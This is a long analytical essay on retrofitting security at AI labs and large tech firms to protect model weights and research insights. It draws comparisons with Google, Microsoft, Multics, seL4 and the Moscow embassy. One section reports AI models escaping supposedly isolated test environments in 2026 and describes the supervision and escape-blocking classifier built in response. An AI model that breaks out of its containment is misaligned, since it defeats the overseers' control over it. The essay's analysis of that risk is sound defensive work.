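Two other results show gaps in the 2025 controls. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Before that, a program could evidently still contact unapproved outside addresses, even if an egress limit slowed what it sent. Anthropic also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Two-party control applies when an employee requests access, so it does not cover automated accounts that already have standing access. Nearly a year after Anthropic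 introduced the rule for employees, it still had enough of these accounts to make reducing them a priority.

The pause is more relevant to the choice between old and new sites than the number of engineers. Anthropic had had capable security staff and a written plan since 2024, but it made its fastest progress when it stopped most product development. Very few competing companies will do that often. The gains from one such effort also don't last, because the same growth in agents and infrastructure continued after the engineers returned to their usual work.

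### The policy of February 2026 and its roadmap

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections, and specified what those protections had to include. Version 3.0, in force since February 24, 2026, is a complete rewrite. Anthropic said the fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the remaining risk. Semafor reported at the time that the company had also dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards fell short. In an April update, Anthropic stressed that it remains free to pause whenever it considers a pause appropriate.

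Anthropic justified the rewrite partly by citing RAND's judgment that SL5, the highest security level, is not currently possible and will require help from national security agencies. A company that commits to reaching that level alone may be promising something it can't do. But a goal that the company can revise gives outsiders little to hold it to. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that because Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time, everything depends on trusting the company.

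The roadmap has had two main security goals. Anthropic calls the broader one "leveling up across the board". It wants to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements by July 1, 2027, on the theory that security depends on the weakest link. The other goal, "moonshot" research, was meant to prepare Anthropic for becoming a target of what it calls "the world's best-resourced attackers". One of the two moonshot projects was a prototype research environment with extreme security, including the ability to operate behind an air gap.

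The two goals competed for the same people. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of the moonshot work from May 15 to September 30 so it could put more effort into general hardening. It also wrote that early discussions had made it doubt whether isolated networks would be practical within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

By October 19, Anthropic considered the prototype broadly complete. According to its updated roadmap, engineers had built test environments, run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and examined which systems would take longest to adapt for air-gapped operation. They had put other work ahead of physical security of the same standard. Anthropic now plans to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future", which is much easier than isolating research. It has not withdrawn its doubts about isolated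 networks in general.

A prototype without the physical controls can test whether researchers could tolerate working that way, but not whether a spy could get in. The productivity measurements could still be very valuable, because the dispute over whether strict isolation would cripple an AI company has so far rested mostly on opinion. Anthropic may now have such measurements, but it hasn't published any.

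In October, Anthropic also added the physical security of data centers to its list of improvements because it is building more of its own data centers. The schedule looks tight because Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could do the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its general hardening is not due until July 2027.

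### OpenAI's proposal and its later restrictions

OpenAI, by contrast, started with what it wanted the industry to build. In its May 2024 post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, it called for research and investment in six areas. The most ambitious was trusted computing for accelerators. Each chip would support attestation, and the weights would stay encrypted until an approved chip loaded them, so an intruder who copied the files from storage could not use them.

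The second area was isolation between networks and between customers of the same cloud. OpenAI considered "air gap" too vague for services that have to be connected, and asked for flexible isolation that would let AI systems work offline when needed. The third was data center operations, including two-person rules, bans on carrying storage devices in or out, and possibly remote switches that cut off a site or wipe its data after an intrusion. The remaining three were audit standards written for AI, the use of AI in cyber defense, and continued research combined with overlapping layers of protection.

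Most of these were requests to chip makers and cloud companies. A laboratory can't add attestation to accelerators it already owns, but it can adopt the two-person rules and the ban on storage devices at a site it controls, and ask for them at a site it rents.

A month later, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described protections that OpenAI already had. Several people had to approve access to storage with sensitive weights, and the research environment could contact only pre-approved internet addresses. These measures resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI reported its limits on outbound traffic more than two years before Anthropic reported blocking such traffic by default, but the two companies may have meant different parts of their networks, so the dates don't prove that OpenAI was ahead.

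A list of approved addresses restricts where data can go, and an egress limit restricts how much can be sent, so each covers a gap in the other. A company may approve a cloud provider's address because its engineers need it, then not notice that the receiving account belongs to a thief, as happened with Ding's uploads. An egress limit would slow the theft of weights by this route, but not the theft of documents.

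OpenAI later tightened access among its own staff. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had restricted discussion of sensitive projects to employees admitted to them, a practice known internally as "tenting". It had also moved some proprietary technology to offline systems, put fingerprint readers on certain rooms and increased security at its data centers. Tenting is a form of compartmentalization that protects insights as well as weights, which most of Anthropic's published controls do not. OpenAI had good reason to protect insights after the 2023 theft from its staff forum. However, the account comes from the newspaper's sources and doesn't show how many projects or people the restrictions cover.

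OpenAI took the strictest measure with Astra, which it released in September 2026. On August 7, according to Reuters, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber attacks, the highest in its safety policy. The policy requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, whereas a model one level below needs them mainly before release. OpenAI strengthened its security requirements for Astra and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet them.

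Stopping work until a team complies reverses the incentive that creates security debt. Normally a team that ignores a new rule gets its results sooner than one that complies. When the work is stopped, the quickest way to get results is to fix the system. Anthropic's exit criteria had the same effect in the spring, and both companies evidently found that asking teams to comply was not enough.

But OpenAI began giving Astra to selected customers on September 3, less than four weeks later. That is enough time for a company to remove accounts, move work to better-protected clusters and close network routes, but not to replace chips, rebuild a data hall or vet thousands of people. OpenAI's requirements probably brought its weakest projects up to the standard of its better ones without making its best infrastructure able to withstand stronger attacks.

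### When isolation turns out not to be isolation

During tests in 2026, AI models from both companies reached outside systems from environments that were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic traced its incidents to a partner's misconfiguration, which had left internet access open, while OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic said its own internal security had played no part. The incidents still matter for preventing theft, because laboratories usually add the same kind of isolation to a live network.

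In a network built to be separate, no cable leads out. In a live network the cables are already there, and isolation normally means a set of rules in the equipment that connects them. People change these rules all the time to keep other work running. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 isolated environments, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per month of a mistake that opens it. The chance that at least one opens in a given month is

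1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

If a second barrier had the same failure rate and failed independently, both would fail together in one environment only about once in 83 years. In practice, the same engineers often configure both barriers with the same tools, so one mistake can open both. This makes it hard to meet RAND's demand for more independent layers at each level. Adding a product from another vendor doesn't meet it if one administrator account controls everything.

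Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now wants testers to check the isolation before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and monitor each run in real time. It also built a classifier that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. These are sensible precautions for any isolated network, whether the threat is an AI model or a spy.

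Slow detection may be the more worrying part. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents, in April 2026, went unnoticed for roughly three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. Copying a terabyte out of a network at 1 megabit per second would take about as long. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic monitors its weights more closely than it monitored those tests. But the company had less reason to monitor the tests because it believed their environments were closed. A laboratory that isolates part of an old network could be tempted to monitor that part less for the same reason.

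### How far up RAND's scale

RAND rates whole systems, so any level assigned to a single measure is approximate. The table gives the level each measure would belong to if the rest of the system were equally strong.

| Measure | Closest level | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party control and software allow-lists at Anthropic | SL3 | Company |
| Anthropic's egress limit | SL3, or SL4 if built into hardware | Company |
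| Outbound traffic blocked unless approved, at both companies | SL3 | Companies |
| Tenting at OpenAI | SL3 to SL4 | Newspaper report |
| OpenAI's offline systems | SL4 to SL5, depending on the physical protection | Newspaper report |
| Anthropic's isolated research prototype | Aims at SL5, without the physical controls | Company |
| Chips that keep weights encrypted, as OpenAI proposed | SL4 and above | Proposal only |

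Anthropic's stated scope leads to a similar placement. It expects to stop roughly the attackers in RAND's third level (SL3), except for employees with access to the weights, whom SL3 includes. By its own account, Anthropic therefore falls somewhat short of SL3. This fits Thiergart's 2025 guess that leading laboratories were moving from SL2 toward SL3. Anthropic's security has surely improved since then, but its stated scope still excludes SL4 and SL5 attackers. OpenAI has published too little for a comparable judgment.

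Outsiders have checked only parts of this. Anthropic holds several security certifications that require audits, such as ISO 27001. The auditors confirm that a company has sound procedures and follows them, but they don't try to steal a model using the resources of a criminal syndicate or a state. Outside experts also audited Anthropic's first design for ASL-3 and suggested important improvements. Anthropic hires teams to attack its systems too, but it hasn't published their detailed results. ITPro noted that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, independently reviewed OpenAI's test incident, but that review concerned how the models behaved, not how well OpenAI guards its weights.

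Since April 2026, the trust that oversees Anthropic has had the power to order an outside review of the company's risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi pointed out that the trust had not used this power for the August report. In the public version of that report, Anthropic listed ten controls on its weights and blacked out its reservations about six of them, without indicating which six. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold these details, since they would help an attacker, but a customer or government that wants to know whether the controls work has to ask someone with access to the unredacted report.

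## Google and Microsoft: rebuilding security while operating

Google and Microsoft each began a large security rebuild after state-linked hackers broke into their systems. Both had far more code to change than Anthropic or OpenAI, and far more people who depended on it daily. They have also published more about the work, over a longer period, so their experience is probably the best available guide to how long a big retrofit takes and which parts of a company resist it.

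### Operation Aurora

In 2009, hackers in China broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies in a campaign known as Operation Aurora. They stole intellectual property from Google and got into selected Gmail accounts. According to a 2024 report by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, the hackers looked for the source code of login systems and the engineers who worked on it (*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*). They also looked for where companies kept the cryptographic keys for their login cookies, keys that let anyone who has them pass as any user.

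Manfra and Snyder (2024) wrote in *CSRB report highlights the need for new approaches* that the intrusion led Google to redesign its internal infrastructure. Both worked for Google, and their post promotes the company's office software to governments as an alternative to Microsoft's. They also argue that security can't be added to existing products as an afterthought, although Google was more than ten years old when it began its redesign.

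### Access by person and device

In most companies at the time, a computer on the office network could reach internal services directly, and staff elsewhere joined that network through an encrypted connection called a VPN. An intruder who took over one office laptop could therefore reach much of what its owner could. Google replaced this with BeyondCorp, in which a computer's access no longer depends on the network it is on.

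When an employee opens an internal web page under BeyondCorp, the request goes to an access proxy, a server in front of the application. For every request, the proxy checks the employee's login and a certificate installed on the device, then looks up whether this person may use the application on this device. It also encrypts and logs the traffic.

These decisions depend on accurate records. Google had device records in several asset management tools, so it built a service to combine them into one trustworthy inventory, SiliconANGLE (2018) reported. It also had to know which applications its staff used and which jobs required them. Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams warned in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (2019) that wrong data can lock out honest employees or let in people who should have no access.

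Google considered closing off the old network one server at a time, but decided this would be hard to coordinate and would disrupt too much work. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes how engineers instead set up a new network segment on the same switches as the old one, applied the final, strict rules to it from the start, and moved computers across as they became ready.

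Google installed a simulator on its computers to find out which were ready to move to the new segment. Each computer stayed on the old network while the simulator compared its traffic with the new rules and recorded any traffic the rules would have blocked. The records showed engineers which programs they still had to fix and who used them. Once a computer's traffic complied, an automatic process moved it to the new segment.

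An AI laboratory could use the same method to close off direct access to its weights. For a few months, it would log every program that opens the weight files. It would then fix those programs so they no longer need direct access, and only then change the permissions. This is much safer than switching off access and waiting for complaints, though the log can miss a tool that someone runs once a year.

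Google eventually had to stop waiting for proof that each move would succeed, because new computers still started on the old network and their users could create new programs that broke the rules. It then moved everyone by default, one office at a time, except people whose jobs depended on programs that engineers had not yet fixed.

### How long it took, and what resisted

Google started the project in 2010, according to *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* (Saltonstall, 2017). Google took years to require a certificate from every device that joined the network, and several more before it could use the inventory to determine what each device was allowed to reach. The last stage went faster. Once the web applications were behind the proxy, Google moved more than half of its computers within a year. Tishbi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most of the basics alone had taken several years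 and that Google was still refining the system.

Web applications were the easy part, and Google had an unusual number of them because it had long preferred software that runs in a browser. Shared file storage was much harder because the common protocol, NFS, lacked the encryption and authentication Google wanted. The company moved home directories onto local disks with cloud backup and replaced most other uses of NFS with Google Drive. Computer-aided design programs depended so heavily on NFS that they needed special solutions. Other desktop programs used their own protocols or contacted license servers in ways the proxy could not handle, so Google eventually built encrypted tunnels for them.

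AI research clusters depend heavily on shared storage, and a training job can't keep its datasets and checkpoints in Google Drive. A laboratory that copied BeyondCorp would therefore have a larger share of the kinds of programs that delayed Google's migration.

Google granted exceptions to the new rules only to essential services that had a concrete plan for complying. Requiring a plan is a good way to keep exceptions from accumulating as they did at Anthropic, provided that someone checks whether teams carry out their plans.

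BeyondCorp is less useful as a route to SL5. Google wanted employees to work from any network, even a coffee shop's. SL5 relies on air gaps, and the strictest rules for insights ban remote work. Checking every request is still valuable inside an isolated network because it limits how far an intruder can get. But the check verifies only that a permitted person is using a permitted device, and Linwei Ding was a permitted person when he began copying Google's files in 2022.

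### Code that one person can't change alone

Google also restricts what software can run in its data centers. Borg, the system that assigns programs to machines there, starts more than 4 billion containers (packaged programs) a week, according to Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*. For services with access to sensitive data, the code normally has to pass through the following steps, which Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* sets out:

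- An engineer other than the author reviews the change and approves it.
- A locked-down build system, which the author can't alter, turns the source code into a program. It signs a certificate that records which sources it used.
- Borg checks the certificate against the service's policy before starting the program. If the check fails, the program doesn't get the credentials it needs to reach other services.
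- Another process checks at least once a day that running programs still comply.

Google's review controls are meant to stop an employee acting alone, or a hacker using an employee's account, from reaching user data. Two employees who work together could still approve each other's changes. Google also admits that it often lacks these controls for changes that outside programmers make to open-source code.

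In an emergency, engineers can bypass the check with a written justification, which alerts the central security team. This is sensible for a company that has to keep its search engine and email running, but an attacker who can cause an outage may also get a chance to run unreviewed code. The strictest rules for protecting insights allow no bypass.

Google has used the check since about 2013. It was easier to introduce because most teams already shared one code repository, one review process and one build system. Lees and Chuvakin say that Google began by only recording violations, but its operations staff then spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually enforces the check on new projects almost from the start. Old projects still need cleaning up, and getting teams with different tools to follow the same rules remains difficult.

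Google's document covers the most important limitation for AI developers in only two sentences. Human review before deployment doesn't suit the "iterative development of machine learning code", so Google uses other controls for that work but doesn't describe them. After a decade of experience with a rule much like the one for weight enclaves, Google still exempts machine learning research from it.

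### Google's security chip

Approved code offers little protection if someone has altered the firmware beneath it. In 2017, Google announced Titan, a security chip it designed for its servers. When a server starts, Titan verifies the signature on the startup firmware before letting the main processor run, so firmware containing an implant should fail the check. Titan also gives each machine a cryptographic identity that Google can compare with its records.

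Google was able to add its Titan security chip as it replaced old machines because it designs many of its own servers. A laboratory that buys or rents complete servers depends on what its suppliers offer. Titan also has to come from a trustworthy factory, since an attacker who tampers with the chip defeats the check.

### The stolen key at Microsoft

In May 2023, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government began reading email in Microsoft's cloud service, Exchange Online. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Google's analysts linked the group to Operation Aurora, so the same hackers may have been trying to steal login keys for some 14 years.

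Storm-0558 could open mailboxes without passwords because it had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a short piece of data that names the user, and signs it with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who has the key can create a validly signed token for any user.

That key should have stopped working long before. Microsoft's login system for consumer accounts was more than 20 years old, and staff replaced its keys by hand. The company had automated the process in its newer system for business customers and planned to do the same for the consumer system, but had not yet done so. After a manual replacement contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys entirely. It had no alert to tell staff how old the keys were.

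A consumer key still should not have opened government mailboxes. But at customers' request, Microsoft had provided a single list of valid keys for its consumer and business systems without adequately updating the software that was supposed to tell the two kinds of key apart. As a result, some applications, including business email, accepted either.

The State Department noticed the intrusion in June because it paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own alarm for unusual access to mailboxes. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group had obtained the key, but by March 2024 it still didn't know how or when the theft had happened, and it lacked the logs to find out. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended keeping such logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards. An AI laboratory could apply the same rule to systems that hold weights, since a thief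 may wait a long time before using a stolen model openly.

### What the Review Board concluded

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It compared Microsoft with other large cloud companies, which had rebuilt their identity systems in response to attacks like Aurora. Google, for example, now records most tokens in a database when it issues them. A forged token may have a valid signature, but it has no entry in the database, so the system can reject it. Google also replaces keys automatically where it can. Each protection the Board recommended was already in use at one or more large providers.

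Microsoft has stressed that state-sponsored hackers are very difficult to defend against. An article in Lawfare replied that these hackers didn't need unimaginably complex methods, because they had found a set of skeleton keys. US agencies considered Storm-0558 highly sophisticated, particularly in its knowledge of login systems. Both views can be right, since a skilled group will use an easy way in when it finds one. But the intrusion is weak evidence of whether a well-run retrofit can stop a top-priority state operation, because Microsoft had left open weaknesses that its competitors had already fixed.

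The Board also advised Microsoft's leaders to consider putting security ahead of new features until the company had made substantial improvements. Bill Gates had given his staff a similar instruction in 2002, but the Board concluded that the company had since drifted away from it, which suggests that security can weaken again after a rebuild once the pressure passes.

### The Secure Future Initiative

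Microsoft announced a company-wide security rebuild, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Later that month, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login step. They got into senior staff's email through an old test application that had far too much access, and later reached some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems. Microsoft had not noticed the danger because nobody needed the account or the application for everyday work.

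This helps explain why Microsoft has worked so hard to find and remove things it no longer uses. TechTarget reported that the company had deleted 730,000 unused applications by its first progress report in September 2024. By July 2026, the total had reached 1.4 million. Joyce, who served on the panel, said in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to eliminate technical debt.

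Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the work so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working for 11 months, or roughly 31,000 years of labour. That is more than 800 times the rough estimate for Anthropic's 2026 effort. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) raised the number of engineers to 35,000. These are Microsoft's own counts and include work on customer products, so they are a better guide to the scale of the effort than to its cost.

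Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, gives the latest results:

| Protection | Share completed |
|---|---|
| Logins that resist phishing, by pairs of user and device | 99.97% |
| Isolation of credentials, so that they don't work across internal boundaries | 98.7% |
| Software pipelines blocked from unapproved package sources | 83% |

The remaining gaps are more serious against a state attacker than they look as percentages. If a company had 500,000 user-device pairs, 0.03 percent would still be 150, and an attacker needs only one. About a sixth of Microsoft's pipelines could apparently still download packages from unapproved sources, which leaves them open to attacks like the one on PyTorch users.

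Microsoft has worked hardest on the signing keys. It now keeps them in dedicated security hardware and replaces them automatically. Microsoft says that by November 2025 it had also moved about 95 percent of the machines that sign tokens for business accounts to confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a program's memory encrypted so that even an administrator can't read it. OpenAI wants similar protection for weights on accelerators. Keys are much easier to protect this way than weights, because they are tiny and only a few small programs need to use them.

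The initiative as a whole is far from finished. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) listed none of its 28 objectives as complete and five as close to completion. According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three had reached their target, three were nearly there and twelve had made significant progress. If the list hasn't changed, the other ten had made less progress after 32 months. Microsoft aims to move critical products and services by 2029 to encryption that a future quantum computer couldn't break.

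State hackers have continued to find weaknesses in Microsoft's products. In July 2025, Microsoft said that Chinese state groups were exploiting flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. Microsoft's first patch had not fully fixed the flaws. They did not affect the cloud version of SharePoint, so this was not another break-in at Microsoft, but it showed that a company can rebuild its own systems while old versions of its code remain exposed elsewhere.

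Neither company claims in its accounts of this work that it could withstand a top-priority state operation. Microsoft writes that "security is never finished" and describes attackers as having fewer ways in, which implies that some remain. Google's checks on production code are mainly meant to stop a person acting alone. Both rebuilds have probably made ordinary state espionage considerably harder, but SL5 is a much higher standard.

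### Shipping products throughout

Google and Microsoft did all this without stopping their businesses. Peck and colleagues report that BeyondCorp's share of Google's technical support requests fell from 0.8 percent to 0.3 percent as the rollout continued, and that it caused 30 percent fewer support problems than comparable internal changes. They also roughly estimated that the time staff saved by no longer needing a VPN was worth more than the whole project cost.

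Microsoft kept launching AI products during its Secure Future Initiative (SFI). Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* therefore rejected the company's claim that SFI was the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history, since the drive that followed Gates's 2002 email had halted development of Microsoft's main software. It is hard to say whether another halt would have made Microsoft safer, but its competitors would have used the time to gain ground.

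Moving to new sites would have been much more disruptive for companies with customers on every continent, and it would not have fixed the problem that let Storm-0558 in. The stolen key would have worked just as well if Microsoft had run the same login software in a new, heavily guarded building. An AI developer that moves to a secure campus but keeps its old code has the same problem.

But keeping everything running also caused some of the weaknesses. Microsoft stopped replacing its keys because an outage had hurt customers, and Google has an emergency bypass because its services can't stay down. An AI laboratory's managers can shut down its research cluster for a week without cutting off outside customers, if they accept the delay to their research. They therefore have more freedom than Google or Microsoft to rebuild it properly.

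## Earlier retrofits: secure kernels, a military helicopter and the US embassy in Moscow

The idea that security has to be designed in from the start goes back to the early 1970s. Computers then cost millions of dollars and served many users at once, and the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share them. It had to rely on the operating system, the software that runs all other programs and controls which files each can open, to keep users with low clearances out of secret files. Experts concluded that existing operating systems couldn't do this and that repairing them wouldn't help. Later retrofits of a military helicopter and an embassy suggest that this conclusion was only partly right.

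### One flaw is enough

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, gave the Air Force the classic form of the argument. The defender has to remove every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. The usual method was to have a "tiger team" of friendly hackers break in and then to patch the holes they used. But if the team fails, that shows only that it found no flaw in the time it had, and each patch can introduce a new flaw.

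Testers are much less likely to find every flaw in a large program than in a small one. Suppose, for illustration, that programmers leave one exploitable flaw per 1,000 lines and that testers find each flaw with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others. The chance that they find every flaw in *n* thousand lines is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 60 percent for 10,000 lines, 6 percent for 54,000 lines and practically zero for a million.

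Anderson therefore wanted one part of the system, the reference monitor, to check every attempt by a program to read or change data. No program should be able to bypass or tamper with the monitor, and it should be small enough to analyse completely. Existing operating systems failed the last requirement because their access checks were scattered through a great deal of other code.

### What became of Multics

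Multics, an operating system from MIT and Honeywell, was a good test case because its designers had taken security more seriously than most of their contemporaries. Paul Karger and Roger Schell still broke into it when they tested it for the Air Force in 1972 and 1973. They also ran a program that repeatedly tried operations the machine should have refused. In about 1,100 hours it found one flaw, a case in which the hardware skipped its access check.

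In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) considered the individual flaws much less important than having shown that an attacker could subvert the system from inside. Someone who gets in once can plant a trap door, a hidden entrance that still works after the vendor has patched the original flaw. Their 1974 report noted that an attacker could hide a trap door in the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. The compiler could then put it back every time engineers rebuilt the system from clean source code. An AI laboratory that rewrites its old code therefore also has to know it can trust its build tools.

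Honeywell moved important security checks from software into the hardware of its next machine, and developers removed many bugs. According to Multicians, a website run by former Multics developers, nobody ever found a back door in the newer machines, though a well-hidden one could have escaped notice. Karger and Schell judged the improved system suitable only for a relatively benign environment, where every user had at least some clearance. They thought that a more hostile environment required rebuilding Multics around a small kernel.

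*Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* (Schroeder, Clark and colleagues, 1977) describes three years of work at MIT on a simpler version of the Multics core, meant to make a security audit feasible. The existing core had about 54,000 lines, which lecture slides from UC Riverside describe as too much to verify formally. The simplified design never replaced the commercial product as a whole. Other teams tried to make Unix and an IBM system run on a small kernel, but the results were generally much slower than the originals.

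The improvements to Multics were still useful. Lippard (2007), who had a small part in the work, recalled in *Lessons for information security from Multics* that Multics became the first commercial operating system to earn a B2 security rating from the US government, the third-highest of seven levels. In the mid-1980s Honeywell reached the highest level with a different system, which it had designed around a small kernel.

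This history supports the claim that engineers couldn't make a large body of old code trustworthy by testing and repairing it, but not the broader claim that security can't be added later. Putting a small, trustworthy layer underneath the old code might still have worked, but in the 1970s nobody could do that without making the system unacceptably slow.

### A verified kernel under an old helicopter

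The strongest evidence that retrofitting can work comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA program. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, hackers working for DARPA attacked the original version and gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere they liked.

The helicopter had two main computers. The flight computer read the sensors and controlled the aircraft. The mission computer ran one large program on Linux that communicated with the ground station and operated the camera. An attacker who got into any part of that program could reach the rest and then send commands to the flight computer.

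The mission computer's new foundation was seL4, a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A microkernel is an operating system core that does little more than share out memory and processor time and pass messages between programs. seL4's developers wrote mathematical proofs about its code, and a computer checked every step. Unlike tests, the proofs cover all possible behaviour of the code.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a 2018 article by seL4's developers, describes the main proofs about the kernel. One shows that the code does what its specification requires, and on one type of processor this proof extends down to the machine code. Another shows that the kernel enforces an access policy, so a component can change another only if the policy allows it, and can never gain a permission that the policy doesn't give it. A similar proof shows that one component can't learn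 another's secrets without permission.

Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding, in stages:

- They put the whole old program, with its copy of Linux, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This added no security but made the later steps possible.
- They split the program into separate virtual machines with narrow channels between them, so that the camera software could no longer reach the software that handled the ground station.
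- They rewrote the most critical parts to run directly on seL4, without Linux.
- They analysed what an attacker could do from each remaining part.

A lot of unverified code was left at the end, as the table shows.

| Part | After the retrofit | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Core of the mission computer | seL4 | Machine-checked proofs |
| Communications, encryption and mission control | New code in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors | Safe from a common class of flaws, but without a proof that it always does the right thing |
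| Network software | Ordinary C code, some of it old | Careful programming; handles only encrypted traffic |
| Camera software | Old code on Linux in its own virtual machine | None; the designers expected flaws |
| Flight computer's operating system | VxWorks, a commercial product | No proof; reachable only through the mission computer |

The flight computer kept running VxWorks because its hardware required it, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018). The paper describes this as less than ideal but acceptable, because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

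### What the red team could and could not do

The hackers, known as the red team, came from the research firm Draper and the security firm AIS. They had all the design documents, source code and finished programs, so they didn't have to spend time finding out how the system worked. They tested the software at the end of each 18-month phase. Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016) reported that by May 2016 they had not broken into anything the project had developed. However, DARPA (2025) wrote that the exercises identified weaknesses, which developers could fix before anyone used the software outside testing.

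In the hardest test, the project gave the red team full control of the virtual machine with the camera software, as if an attack had already succeeded. The team couldn't break out of the virtual machine, and the worst it could do was send false camera data, which the mission software checked before using. In February 2017, the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. Some subsystems failed, but the aircraft stayed on course and the onboard safety pilot never touched the controls.

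This is good evidence that the partitions worked, but the test was easier than an SL5 attack. Two firms are much weaker than a state that can put 1,000 people on a single operation. The test didn't include a doctored chip, and the proofs assume that the hardware works as documented. Cofer and colleagues also noted that there is no straightforward defense against an attacker who takes over an authorised user's identity. The tool that assembled the final software was mostly unverified, which leaves some room for the kind of compiler attack that Karger and Schell had described.

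The same method also worked on two US Army ground vehicles, according to CSIRO's *Starting 2017 off strong* (2017). But adoption has been slow. Collins Aerospace (2025), whose predecessor took part in HACMS, was still reporting an initial integration of seL4 into its current mission software eight years after the helicopter flight.

### From one helicopter to an AI cluster

The helicopter's most valuable secret was a cryptographic key, and only one small component had to handle it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* warned that the method brings diminishing returns when security depends on too many trusted components, or on very large ones. An AI training cluster is close to the worst case, because terabytes of weights are spread over the memory of thousands of accelerators, where training code, drivers and firmware all handle them.

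Accelerators make this harder because they run their own firmware and can exchange data across the network without involving the kernel each time. A developer can restrict what memory an accelerator can access, but the proofs would not cover an implant inside the accelerator.

The work needed for the proofs would also be a problem. The original proof of seL4 took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, a million lines of training software would take about 2,000 person-years. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce this, perhaps enough to make it practical. But someone first has to specify exactly what the code should do, and researchers change their training code every day because they don't yet know what works.

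The proofs also leave out timing channels, in which one program signals to another by varying how long it takes to do something. How much this matters depends on the size of the secret. At 100 bits per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 2,500 years to leak. Two megabytes of training code would take less than two days, and a 256-bit key that unlocks the weights would take under three seconds.

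The method is much more promising at the edge of the cluster. A gateway that holds keys, checks approvals and counts outgoing data has only a few jobs, and they rarely change. A developer could build one on seL4 and place it in front of an existing cluster, much as the helicopter's mission computer shields the flight computer. RAND's design for a new secure data center also uses formal methods. Malicious code inside the cluster could still disguise weights as permitted output, so the developer would need a low egress limit. But it would be much harder for an attacker to switch off that limit by hacking the gateway.

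### An embassy with microphones in the concrete

The US embassy in Moscow shows that a new building is not necessarily secure. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how each would build a new embassy in the other's capital. The host country would supply the materials for the structure and build it, and the owner's workers would finish the inside of the top four floors.

*Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'* (Hyde, 1990), a statement by the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, lists the State Department's reasons for accepting Soviet labour. The department thought Soviet workers might be cheaper, pointed out that the Soviets had built every other foreign embassy in Moscow, and worried that if Americans built the Moscow embassy, Soviet workers would have the right to build the Soviet embassy in Washington. US intelligence agencies were confident that they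 could find and disable any listening devices.

According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987), the Soviets took far more care in Washington than the Americans did in Moscow.

| | Soviet practice in Washington | US practice in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Poured on site only | Precast parts, made off site by the Soviets with no US supervision |
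| Supervision | About 30 people for 100 workers | 20 to 30 people for 600 to 800 workers |
| Blueprints | "Office area" and little else | Nearly all offices labelled by name |
| Materials | Inspected before use; work stopped if there were doubts | Looser inspection, so as not to slow construction |
| Cameras | Many, inside and outside | Installed, but soon disabled by "mishaps" |

Construction of the US embassy in Moscow started in 1979. The following year Victor Sheymov, a KGB officer who had defected, warned that the KGB planned to put devices in the concrete and steel beams and to tunnel to the foundations so that it could add more devices later. US intelligence had independent confirmation in 1982, but construction continued until August 1985, when the Americans locked the Soviet workers out. The building was then about 65 percent complete.

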